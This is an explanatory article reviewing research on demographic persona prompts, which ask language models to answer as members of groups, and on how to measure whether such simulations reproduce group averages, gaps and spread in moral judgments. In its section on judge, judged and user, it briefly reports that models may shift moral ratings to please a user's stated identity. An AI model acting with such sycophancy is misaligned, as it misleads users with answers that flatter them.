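# Demographic persona prompting and the moral judgments of human groups

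## What a demographic persona prompt is and what it is meant to recover

A demographic persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, gender, nationality, religion, or political leaning. Social scientists and AI researchers use such prompts to simulate how groups of people would fill in a survey or judge a dilemma. On moral questions, they hope that the model's answers will differ from group to group as people's answers do, and that the simulated members of a group will disagree with one another about as much as the real members do.

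*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a typical demographic persona prompt. It tells the model to simulate a single respondent and lists the person's age group, sex, education, country and whether they live in an urban or rural area. The model must then "predict how this specific person would answer" a survey question and return one number, with no explanation. One of the questions comes from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. It asks how justifiable it is to avoid paying a fare on public transport, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

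A single reply reveals little about a group. If the profile describes a rural Japanese woman in her sixties and the model answers 2, that answer could suit one such woman and not her neighbor, since real women who fit the description will not all agree. The researcher therefore asks the question with many profiles, groups the replies by country, age or sex, and compares them with real people's replies grouped the same way. Chen and colleagues had replies from 91,774 people in 63 countries for this comparison. It also helps to know how the same model answers without a persona (the unprompted model), because a persona prompt that doesn't change the answers hasn't simulated anyone.

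The wording of persona prompts varies widely. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, opened with a bare statement such as "You are a conservative person" and added that responses should mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) asks the model to answer "as if you are" a member of the group. All of these are persona prompts, although asking a model to predict someone may not be equivalent to asking it to be someone.

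### Why researchers want simulated groups

The obvious reasons to survey a model instead of people are money and time. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can complete in minutes a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars with people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, add that representative samples are hard to draw and that some people never respond. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than chasing a false one.

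Simulated respondents are most tempting for small groups. A random survey of a thousand people will include about ten members of a religious minority that makes up 1% of a country, too few to tell us much about the group. A model can produce ten thousand simulated members overnight, but they contain no new information about the minority. They only give a precise estimate of how the model represents the group, which may be inaccurate.

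Other researchers care less about saving on surveys than about whose morality a model reflects. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 23 models with publicly available weights to human annotators on three subjective tasks, including judging offensiveness. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models best matched the judgments of White, college-educated annotators, so their default was not neutral. Persona prompts can then test whether a model moves away from that default when asked to, and whether its new answers match the named group's actual judgments.

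A further, more ambitious hope is that one model could represent several moral outlooks instead of giving everyone the same verdict. Persona prompts are an easy way to try this because they require no retraining. But errors matter more here than in a pilot study, because if a system misrepresents secular people's views to religious users, those users learn something false about their neighbors.

### The first silicon samples

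*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), first released as a preprint in September 2022, started this line of work. The researchers took real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each one's recorded attributes into a short first-person autobiography, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". OpenAI's GPT-3 continued the text, and the researchers treated the continuation as that respondent's answer. They called this silicon sampling.

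"Out of One, Many" tests whether a language model has algorithmic fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds that exist within particular human groups. The paper sets four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's output from human text, and they should be able to infer the persona's background from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from that background, and the relations among attributes, attitudes and behavior should match those in human data.

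GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to the real ones and mostly remained close within subgroups, but the fit was weak for pure independents, who lean toward neither party. One of the studies cost $29 to run. Argyle and colleagues expected GPT-3's answers to match those of groups, not individuals, a restriction that later enthusiasts have sometimes ignored.

However, vote choice is an easy test, because someone who identifies as a strong Republican will almost certainly vote Republican. Moral and social attitudes are much harder to predict from a profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) examined 15 attitude questions from the European Social Survey in 28 countries. A profile that included even the respondent's personal values accounted for only about 19% of the variation in answers. The other 81% is disagreement among people with the same profile, plus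 some noise in how people answer surveys. A method that predicts votes well therefore still needs to be tested on moral judgments.

### Averages, gaps and spread

The statement that a model "reproduces the moral views of older people" can mean three things. It may mean that the average simulated older person answers like the average real one. It may mean that the model reproduces the between-group gap, which is the difference between the average answers of two groups, here older and younger people. Or it may mean that the model reproduces the within-group spread, so that simulated older people differ from each other as much as real older people do. Invented figures for the fare-dodging question show how one of these can be true while another is false.

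| | Average, younger | Average, older | Between-group gap | Typical distance from own group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Model that is too lenient throughout | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Model that exaggerates the gap | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Model that loses the spread | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that matched every group's average exactly would also match the gaps between groups. Real models only come close, and small errors in the averages can be large relative to the gap. The model that exaggerates the gap misses each average by only 0.3 on a ten-point scale, yet its gap is more than twice the human one. The smaller the true difference between two groups, the less we can infer from a close match on averages about whether a model reproduces that difference.

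Caricature is the error of simulating a larger gap between groups than the human one, in the direction of a known or supposed difference. Convergence is the opposite error, where simulated groups differ less than the real groups do. Flattening is the error of simulating less spread within a group than exists among the humans in it. Caricature and flattening can occur together. Anthis and colleagues describe how this happens when a simulation adds a previously missing group, which increases variety across groups, but portrays everyone in that group as the same stereotype.

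Suchecki and Florès found roughly this combination. They matched 14,000 simulated respondents one-to-one with real ones and ran them on two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. For each profile, they estimated the expected answer from people who fit it. The correlation between the expected and simulated answers was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' answers. The simulated respondents were therefore more typical of their profiles than the real ones were. The profile also produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the human ones.

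Predicting what one particular person thinks is a separate task. The simulated answers correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individuals, compared with roughly 0.44 for the best possible prediction from the profile alone. Chen and colleagues similarly compared four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models) with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, the table was more accurate than every model, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

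Which failure matters depends on what the simulated respondents are used for. Suchecki and Florès would accept them for testing a questionnaire or comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment. That seems right as a default, though comparing segments still requires the simulated gaps between them to be roughly the right size.

### Where a simulated group's spread comes from

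Simulated members of a group can differ for two reasons. Their profiles may differ in other respects (older people include men and women, and people from cities and rural areas), or the model may give different answers to the same profile on different runs. This variation between runs has to represent all the differences between people that the profile leaves out. How well it does so depends on the model's training and temperature setting.

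van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual training sequence. Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The product is a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular habit of obeying instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually also on people's preferences between responses. The product of this further training is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind every chatbot. The GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, which is why they wrote autobiographies for it to continue. Most later studies give orders to instruction-tuned models, so the early success and the later results concern rather different objects.

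Temperature controls how random the model's choice of next word is. The model assigns a probability to every candidate word. At temperature 1 it draws according to those probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable word. In between, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives 70% to "acceptable" and 30% to "wrong", a temperature of 0.5 turns this into about 84% and 16%. Low temperatures therefore remove disagreement that was present in the model's probabilities. Argyle and colleagues used 0.7, and Chen and colleagues used 1.

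Raising the temperature is not a general fix. If a model puts 99% on one answer at temperature 1, recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature above 5. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls, but correctly put the distribution at 70/30 when asked for it in a single call.

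Some researchers ask a model directly what percentage of a group holds an opinion, instead of simulating one person at a time. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), instruction-tuned models were generally better than their base versions at estimating these percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of those tested. Such estimates can be useful, but they don't provide a set of simulated people.

### The judge, the judged and the user

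A persona prompt sets the demographics of the person judging, whereas much research on bias in moral judgment changes the demographics of the person being judged. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and rewrote each in 26 ways, changing the pronoun or marking the subject as a man, a woman or non-binary. Nine models then labeled every version fair or unfair. The models favored non-binary subjects and disfavored male ones, but the study didn't test whether a model can answer as men or as women do.

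An experiment can vary the demographics of both the persona and the people in the dilemma. Kim and colleagues gave models older and younger personas and had them decide whether a car should spare older or younger people. The persona's age and the potential victims' ages are separate variables, and a table row labeled "age" could refer to either.

Stating the user's identity is easy to confuse with both. "You are a conservative" assigns the model a role, whereas "I am a conservative" describes the person it is talking to. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) documents that moral ratings can shift in the second case too. A plausible reason is sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that please the user. Producing answers that please a conservative user does not require much information about how conservatives judge.

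### Four tests of moral judgment

Much of the evidence on moral personas comes from four sources of human data. One is the moral foundations questionnaire, which scores how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals and conservatives tend to score differently on it, so researchers can check whether personas reproduce that difference. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered the questionnaire with no persona, with a stated ideology and with added demographic details.

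The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of volunteers decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not save everyone. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Many participants also reported their own age, income, religion and politics, so researchers can compare the choices a model makes under a persona with those of volunteers who fit the same description. The volunteers were not a random sample of any population.

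On the Reddit forum AITA, people describe a quarrel from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. These conflicts are messier and more ordinary than dilemmas about runaway cars. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) scored how much each persona blamed the poster. A weakness of the human data is that the judges are anonymous, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) had to estimate their mix of ages and genders from what users had said about themselves, then draw personas from that estimate.

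In the World Values Survey, people rate how justifiable various acts are, from claiming government benefits without entitlement to divorce and abortion, on the same 1-to-10 scale as in the fare-dodging example. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on these questions for its measure of moral acceptability. Because interviewers ask the same questions in many countries and record each person's age, sex and education, researchers can compare answers both between countries and among people within one.

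## How to measure whether group differences have been recovered

A researcher who has human answers for every group must still decide what counts as a match. Most measures use the between-group gap and the within-group spread. Researchers usually express the spread as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a member's answer and the group's average. Its square, the variance, is convenient because the total variance in people's answers is the variance between groups plus the variance within them.

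### The share explained by group

Many studies fold the gap and the spread into one number, the share explained by group:

η² = between-group variance / total variance

η² measures how much of the variation in answers is explained by group membership. It ranges from 0, when all groups have the same average, to 1, when everyone in a group gives the same answer and only the groups differ. Chen and colleagues calculate η² for real people and for the model, then subtract the human value from the model's to get what they call a stereotyping index. A positive index means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

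An invented example shows what the index can and can't detect. Two equally large groups of people average 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 3, so each group sits 0.5 away from it and the between-group variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The within-group variance is 1, so η² = 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. Suppose we try to reproduce these groups with three simulations.

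| Invented data | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | |
| Simulation A: right gap, too little spread | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.74 | +0.54 |
| Simulation B: gap too large, right spread | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Simulation C: too little of both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Simulation A flattens the groups and Simulation B caricatures them, and either error raises η². Simulation C has lost four fifths of both the gap and the spread, yet its index is perfect. For two groups of equal size, η² = d²/(d² + 4), where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so shrinking the gap and the spread by the same factor leaves η² unchanged.

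When caricature and flattening occur together, η² can't separate them. A simulation with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have an η² of 0.92, but you couldn't tell from that figure how much each error contributed. η² also ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that swapped the two groups' averages would get the disagreement backwards and still score 0.20. A high index is therefore good evidence that a model's answers are too predictable from the group, but it isn't evidence of caricature unless the gap (with its sign) and the spread are reported separately. Chen and colleagues also compare gaps directly, by dividing the model's gap by the human one.

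Suchecki and Florès get around part of the problem by measuring everything in units of human variance. They start with the share of variation in answers that all the attributes in a profile explain together, a measure related to η². This share was 0.731 for GPT-5-mini and 0.695 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 0.192 for people. By this measure, GPT-5-mini appears to exaggerate the attributes' influence more than Gemini does. But GPT-5-mini's answers also varied less overall, with a total variance of 0.615 of the human figure, compared with 0.872 for Gemini. Dividing the explained variance by the human total reverses the order, giving 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.617 for Gemini. The variance that the profile leaves unexplained was 0.147 of the human total for GPT-5-mini and 0.255 for Gemini, compared with 0.808 for people.

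The same step shows that Simulation C has far less variance than real people, both between and within groups. In the invented example, real people have a between-group variance of 0.20 and a within-group variance of 0.80, as shares of their total variance. As shares of that same human total, Simulation C's variances are 0.008 and 0.03.

η² also treats answer codes as numbers, which makes sense for a scale from 1 to 10 and none for a choice between "favor", "oppose" and "depends". For unordered answers, Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V. It compares the number of people in each group who gave each answer with the number we would expect if all groups answered alike, and it too runs from 0 to 1. Too much uniformity within groups can raise it just as it raises η².

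η² also tends to come out too high in small samples. Even if k groups don't differ, the averages of the N people who answer will differ by chance, and η² will average about (k − 1)/(N − 1). That is 0.06 for seven political categories and 100 respondents, and 0.69 for 63 countries and 91 respondents. Chen and colleagues took the human values from the full surveys and the model values from about 100 respondents per question, without correcting for sample size, so an index of a few hundredths may be due to chance. Chance can't explain the indices above 0.5 that they found for political views. The simplest remedy would be to calculate the human η² from random samples as small as the simulated one.

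### Distances between whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average and still answer very differently. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* reports a real case in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The men answered 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women answered 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so the difference in averages is zero, even though the men cluster near the middle and the women disagree sharply.

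The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, measures such differences. If each group's answers are heaps of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one group's heaps into the other's, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of scale points it travels. When the groups are the same size, we can calculate it by sorting each group's answers, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences within pairs. Here the pairs are 2 and 1, 2 and 1, 3 and 3, and 3 and 5. Their differences are 1, 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.0.

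For groups of any size, the calculation uses cumulative shares, meaning the share of a group that answered at or below each point.

| Share answering at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference, ignoring sign | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences again sum to 1.0. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, which occurs when everyone in one group answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 5. The distance is never smaller than the gap between the two groups' averages, and any excess comes from differences in the shapes of the distributions.

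Simpler measures add up the differences in the share of answers each option receives. They suit unordered answers, but on a scale they treat a shift from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" the same as a shift to the neighboring point.

Researchers use the earth mover's distance for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The distance between a simulated group and the real group of the same name measures how accurate the simulation is. The distance between two groups from the same source, both real or both simulated, measures how far apart they are. A simulation can be fairly accurate for each group and still get the distance between groups wrong, because small errors can be larger than a small gap, as they can when comparing averages.

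### Many groups at once

Ninety societies form 4,005 pairs, which is too many gaps to report individually. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) summarize them with two numbers. Their human data are ratings of how appropriate 150 everyday acts are, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular setting. For each act, they divide the standard deviation of the model's 90 society averages by the standard deviation of the real ones. This ratio measures whether the differences are the right size. They also correlate the model's averages with the real ones across societies, which measures how well the model predicts where people approve more and where they approve less.

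GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rather than answering as a member of it. The ratios were 0.43 to 0.49, so the models made societies too similar. The average correlations were 0.23 to 0.33, so the models also often put societies in the wrong order. Either fault could have occurred without the other, so a study that reports only a correlation doesn't show whether the differences between societies were the right size.

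The correlation of distances compares groups across many questions at once. For every pair of groups, the researcher calculates how far apart the real groups are, averaged over the questions, does the same for the simulated groups, and correlates the two lists. A high value means that groups that disagree more in reality also tend to disagree more in the simulation. Like any correlation, it doesn't measure whether the differences are the right size. If three pairs of real groups are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 apart and the simulated pairs are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 apart, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every difference is twice too large. It also doesn't measure whether the differences are in the right direction, because the distance between two groups is the same whichever one is stricter.

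Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, applied this measure to groups defined by up to four attributes. For several Qwen and Llama models, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 on questions from US opinion polls and were similarly weak or negative on Moral Machine dilemmas. The paper concludes that groups that really disagree receive similar simulated answers (convergence). That may be true, but a weak correlation can't establish it, because the simulated groups could differ widely, with the largest differences between the wrong pairs. The test was also hard because it included only pairs of groups that disagree strongly, which leaves less variation in the human distances for a model to match.

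Pairs of groups aren't independent evidence either. Ten groups make 45 pairs, but each group appears in nine of them, so one badly simulated group distorts a fifth of the data. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) handles this by shuffling the group labels many times to see what correlations arise by chance. He compared earth mover's distances between real US groups with distances between the same groups in the internal activity of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. The best correlations were about 0.6, well above chance. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. A model can therefore represent fairly well which groups disagree with each other and still barely use that information when it answers.

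### What to compare a score with

A distance of 0.35 from the real answers is hard to interpret without a baseline, so some studies compare models with random answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) does this using the earth mover's distance. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses a score on which 0 is no better than giving every option equal weight and 100 is a perfect match. The best of its 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. However, a model can easily beat random answers without recovering any group differences, by giving every group the same sensible answer.

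A better way to test the persona is to compare its score with the unprompted model's score against the same human group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* subtracts the unprompted score from the persona score to measure steerability, which is how far the persona prompt moves the answers toward those of the group it names. For the offensive Reddit comment, we can calculate these distances and averages from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to the five ratings.

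| Llama 3.1 70B on one comment | Earth mover's distance from the four men | Earth mover's distance from the four women | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 0.97 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| Persona: man | 0.35 | | 2.45 |
| Persona: woman | | 1.30 | 1.20 |

Both personas moved the model closer to the group they named, but the two personas differ by 1.25 points on average, whereas the real men and women had identical averages. Improvement over the unprompted model is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a persona prompt recovers group differences.

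Persona prompts don't always match people's answers better than the same model does without a persona. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) tested two open-weight chat models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the US World Values Survey. Adding the respondent's demographics to the prompt did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Without the no-persona comparison, a reader might have credited the persona with answers the models would have got right anyway.

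Comparing the model with a lookup table of what people with given demographics usually answer tests whether the model adds any information to the demographics. Chen and colleagues build their table from half of the survey respondents and score it on the other half, so that no one's own answer helps to predict it. For the World Values Survey, the table uses respondents of the same country, education and age group, or everyone from the country if there are fewer than 20 such respondents. A version that returns only the most common answer can predict individual answers, but it can't be used to judge spread because it gives everyone with the same profile the same answer. Judging spread requires the full distribution of answers, which their table can also return.

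The table arguably has an unfair advantage, since it contains real answers to the question being tested. A researcher with a new question has no such table, so a model that is less accurate than the table on old questions might still offer the best guess available. That justifies using models for pilot studies, but it doesn't support the claim that the model has learned how demographic groups think, because that claim is about questions where the answer is known.

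Comparing two halves of the human sample shows how good a score could be. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) randomly split the respondents to three Pew Research Center surveys 100 times and measured the earth mover's distance between the halves. The distance averaged 0.057, 0.081 and 0.091 for the three surveys. Simulated samples from two base models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, were 0.22 to 0.43 away from the real respondents, so sampling noise could account for only a small part of their error.

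A perfect simulation could score below the distance between halves, which Moon and colleagues treat as a lower bound. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) explains that each half has only half the respondents, which raises the noise by a factor of √2, and that comparing two noisy halves, instead of one noisy sample with the truth, raises it by another √2. Together these double the expected distance, so if the distance between halves is 0.057, a model that reproduced the true distribution exactly would score around 0.03. A simulation that is itself a limited sample of respondents also has noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) allows for this by comparing the target with a separate group of real people as large as the simulated group.

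*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests whether answers to different questions that rise and fall together across real groups also do so across simulated ones. It uses shuffled data, which have no such structure, as a low reference point for its scores and a near-noiseless split of the human sample as a high one. Persona prompting recovered some of the structure, with a correlation of 0.16 for pairs of questions and 0.24 for pairs of topics.

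### Noise and selection in the human sample

The gap measured between human groups is also an estimate. For two groups of n people with the same standard deviation s, its standard error is s × √(2/n). With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.14. In the invented example, where the true gap is 1.0, about 95% of such surveys would find a gap between 0.72 and 1.28, which is precise enough to detect Simulation B's error. If the true gap were 0.2, the standard error would be most of the gap, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 800 people per group. For a minority with ten members in a survey of a thousand, the standard error of the gap from everyone else is about 0.32. For the Reddit comment, with four raters of each sex, it is about 1.0, so we can't rule out that men and women in general differ by 1.25 points, as Llama's personas did.

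This noise distorts ratios the most. If the true gap is 0.3, most surveys with 100 people per group will find a gap between 0.02 and 0.58. A simulated gap of 0.5 could then look slightly too small or more than 20 times too large, depending on the sample.

Differences between groups are much noisier to measure than averages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared how the questions ranked in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.98 when questions were ranked by average answer, but only 0.35 when they were ranked by the difference between ideological groups.

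The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the agreement between halves into the reliability of the full sample. For r = 0.35 it gives 0.52, and the square root of that, 0.72, is roughly the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could be expected to reach. A score of 0.6 would therefore be very good here, though it would be mediocre for predictions of average answers. One of the study's fine-tuned models matched a half-sample better (0.47) than the other half did. A model can do this without knowing more than the public, because its predictions have no sampling noise of their own.

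Averaging over many questions makes estimates of human group differences much more reliable. Robbani's human distances, which average up to 300 questions for each pair of groups, have a reliability of 0.985 or higher. Estimates are less reliable for narrower groups. Hu and colleagues left groups such as women aged 30 to 49 out of SimBench because combining attributes leaves too few people to give a stable target.

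Sampling noise also biases the comparison, because chance differences add to real ones. Small human samples make many groups look further apart than they are, so a model that reproduced the true differences would appear to understate them. Small simulated samples have the opposite effect and make a model appear to exaggerate the differences. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, each society's average was based on a median of 54 ratings. They corrected for noise by splitting each society's respondents in two and counting only the differences that appeared in both halves. This raised the ratio of simulated to real variation from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54, so most of the shortfall was not due to noise in the human data.

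No such correction exists for bias from who chose to take part. The Moral Machine has so many volunteers that sampling noise hardly matters for large groups, but conservatives who seek out a website about driverless cars may not judge like conservatives in general. If volunteers from different groups resemble each other more than the groups at large do, a model that reproduces the true population gap will appear to exaggerate it. Researchers can at best check the sample against other evidence. In the average society Eriksson and colleagues studied, 70% of participants were students, and the average age was 28. On three values that representative surveys also measure, such as belief in God, the society averages correlated between 0.73 and 0.85 with the representative ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its average correlation with the students' answers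 was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt, so the surplus of students doesn't explain why the model did badly.

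## How the wording and detail of the persona change the answers

A prompt can describe the same person in many ways, and there are several ways to turn a model's replies into a distribution of answers. If the gap between two simulated groups changes with these choices, we can't tell from one prompt how well a model reproduces the real gap.

In an early study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 17 instruction-tuned models label texts for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment, with and without a profile of the imagined reader. Adding profiles changed up to 80% of a model's labels. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile fixed changed 2% to 14% of the labels from OpenAI's InstructGPT, depending on the dataset, and 8% to 35% of those from OPT-IML, a Meta model. Removing the instruction and leaving only the profile and text changed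 up to 95% of OPT-IML's labels.

Much of this instability had nothing to do with personas. On the sentiment texts, a paraphrase changed 24% of OPT-IML's labels even without a profile. The models that responded most to profiles also didn't match human labels any better, so a strong response to a persona isn't evidence of accuracy. All 17 models are now obsolete, but the same problems appear in newer ones.

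### Forms of address and demographic cues

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* reviewed 47 earlier papers to see how people write persona prompts. Thirty addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), and 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). Four used an interview format, in which the prompt contains questions about gender and race with the answers filled in, and the model answers the next question. To convey identity, most papers used a plain label, some used a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'"), and a few used an indirect cue such as "Ms. Garcia".

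The experiment combined each of the three formats with each of the three cues and used two phrasings of every combination. It tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B, OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-3-27B) and no frontier model. The 15 personas combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. For each prompt, the models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. They also answered 100 Pew survey questions as members of the eight groups that had human answers.

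The researchers measured stereotyping by counting marked words, which are words that occur significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of White or male personas. For example, "resilience" was a marked word for Black women. The table gives the effect of each choice compared with a direct prompt that uses a plain label.

| Change to the prompt | Marked words | Distance from human survey answers |
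|---|---|---|
| Interview instead of "you are" | 3.5 to 15.3 fewer, all five models | 0.006 to 0.019 lower in four models, no clear change in one |
| Third person instead of "you are" | No consistent change | Lower in one model, higher in one, no clear change in three |
| Name instead of label | 4.5 to 18.9 fewer, all five models | Lower in one model, higher in one, no clear change in three |
| Form-like entry instead of label | 2.1 to 6.3 fewer, all five models | Lower in one model, no clear change in four |

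Only the interview format helped fairly consistently on both measures, and its effect on survey answers was small. When the prompt used plain labels, the interview format cut the average earth mover's distance from 0.14 to 0.12 in OLMo-2-7B, the model that fitted the human answers best. Random answers scored 0.25, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma did no better than that in most formats.

According to the paper's abstract, names also improve the fit, but its survey results don't support that for most models. The two tests reward opposite behavior. The researchers reason that self-descriptions shouldn't differ merely because of race or gender, but survey answers should differ wherever the real groups do. A name that the model only weakly connects with a group could therefore reduce stereotyping and still make the groups' answers converge. The survey measure wouldn't reveal that convergence, because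 it compares each simulated group with its human counterpart, not the gaps between groups.

Changing the prompt format can also affect whether a model keeps the persona and which language it writes in. With some combinations of interview prompt and group, Gemma dropped the persona in every reply and presented itself as an AI assistant. The researchers removed such replies before counting marked words, so Gemma's large improvement was measured only on the remaining replies. OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when the prompt used the third person and a plain label, but wrote all of them in English in the interview format.

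Two studies in which models learn the *user's* identity, rather than take on a persona themselves, offer further evidence that cues aren't interchangeable. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models six kinds of cue before asking for advice, writing help or a verdict on AITA posts. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Earlier conversations written by real members of the groups did so in 9, and a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in 1. On the AITA posts, models tended to agree with Reddit's verdicts more often for Black users than for White users when the cue was a past conversation, but less often when the user stated their race.

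Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested GPT-5.2, a newer model, and two small open ones. They measured how each demographic cue shifted the answers to thousands of requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The shifts for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same, with a correlation of 0.98, while different cues for the same race gave a correlation of only 0.66. Similar advice for both races is desirable here, since race shouldn't affect the correct answer. But adding a line about the user changes the answers in ways that have little to do with the group. Researchers who use only one kind of cue in a persona experiment can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the group.

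### Adding attributes

Beck and colleagues found that a combination of attributes changed more labels than any single attribute in 63% of their experiments. But a fuller profile can move answers away from those of the unprompted model without making the personas differ more from one another, if each added attribute pushes all of them in the same direction.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked for separation between personas inside the model. They began with age and gender, then added education, decision style (such as analytical or risk-seeking) and background, using a short first-person paragraph for each. They calculated the distance between personas as follows:

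1. The model answers 72 open-ended questions as each persona.
2. The researchers record the final-layer hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes just before it chooses each word.
3. They average these over all the answers, which gives one list, or vector, per persona.
4. They take the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors and average those distances.

| Average distance between personas | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background | Total fall |
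|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

The paper calls this contraction persona manifold collapse. Its text and table both give a fall from 14.38 to 5.90 for the tuned Qwen-72B. However, a figure caption gives 9.79 for the fourth level, which would be a fall of only 32%, and 5.41 for a fifth level that is not in the table. Both sets of figures show a contraction, but the discrepancy makes its size less certain.

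Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning amplifies the collapse, but the table allows another reading. With the fullest profiles, the tuned models keep personas about as far apart as the base models do (5.90 against 5.97 for Qwen-72B). The distance between personas falls further in the tuned models because it starts much higher. If distances are comparable before and after tuning, tuning may mainly exaggerate the difference between personas that consist only of an age and a gender.

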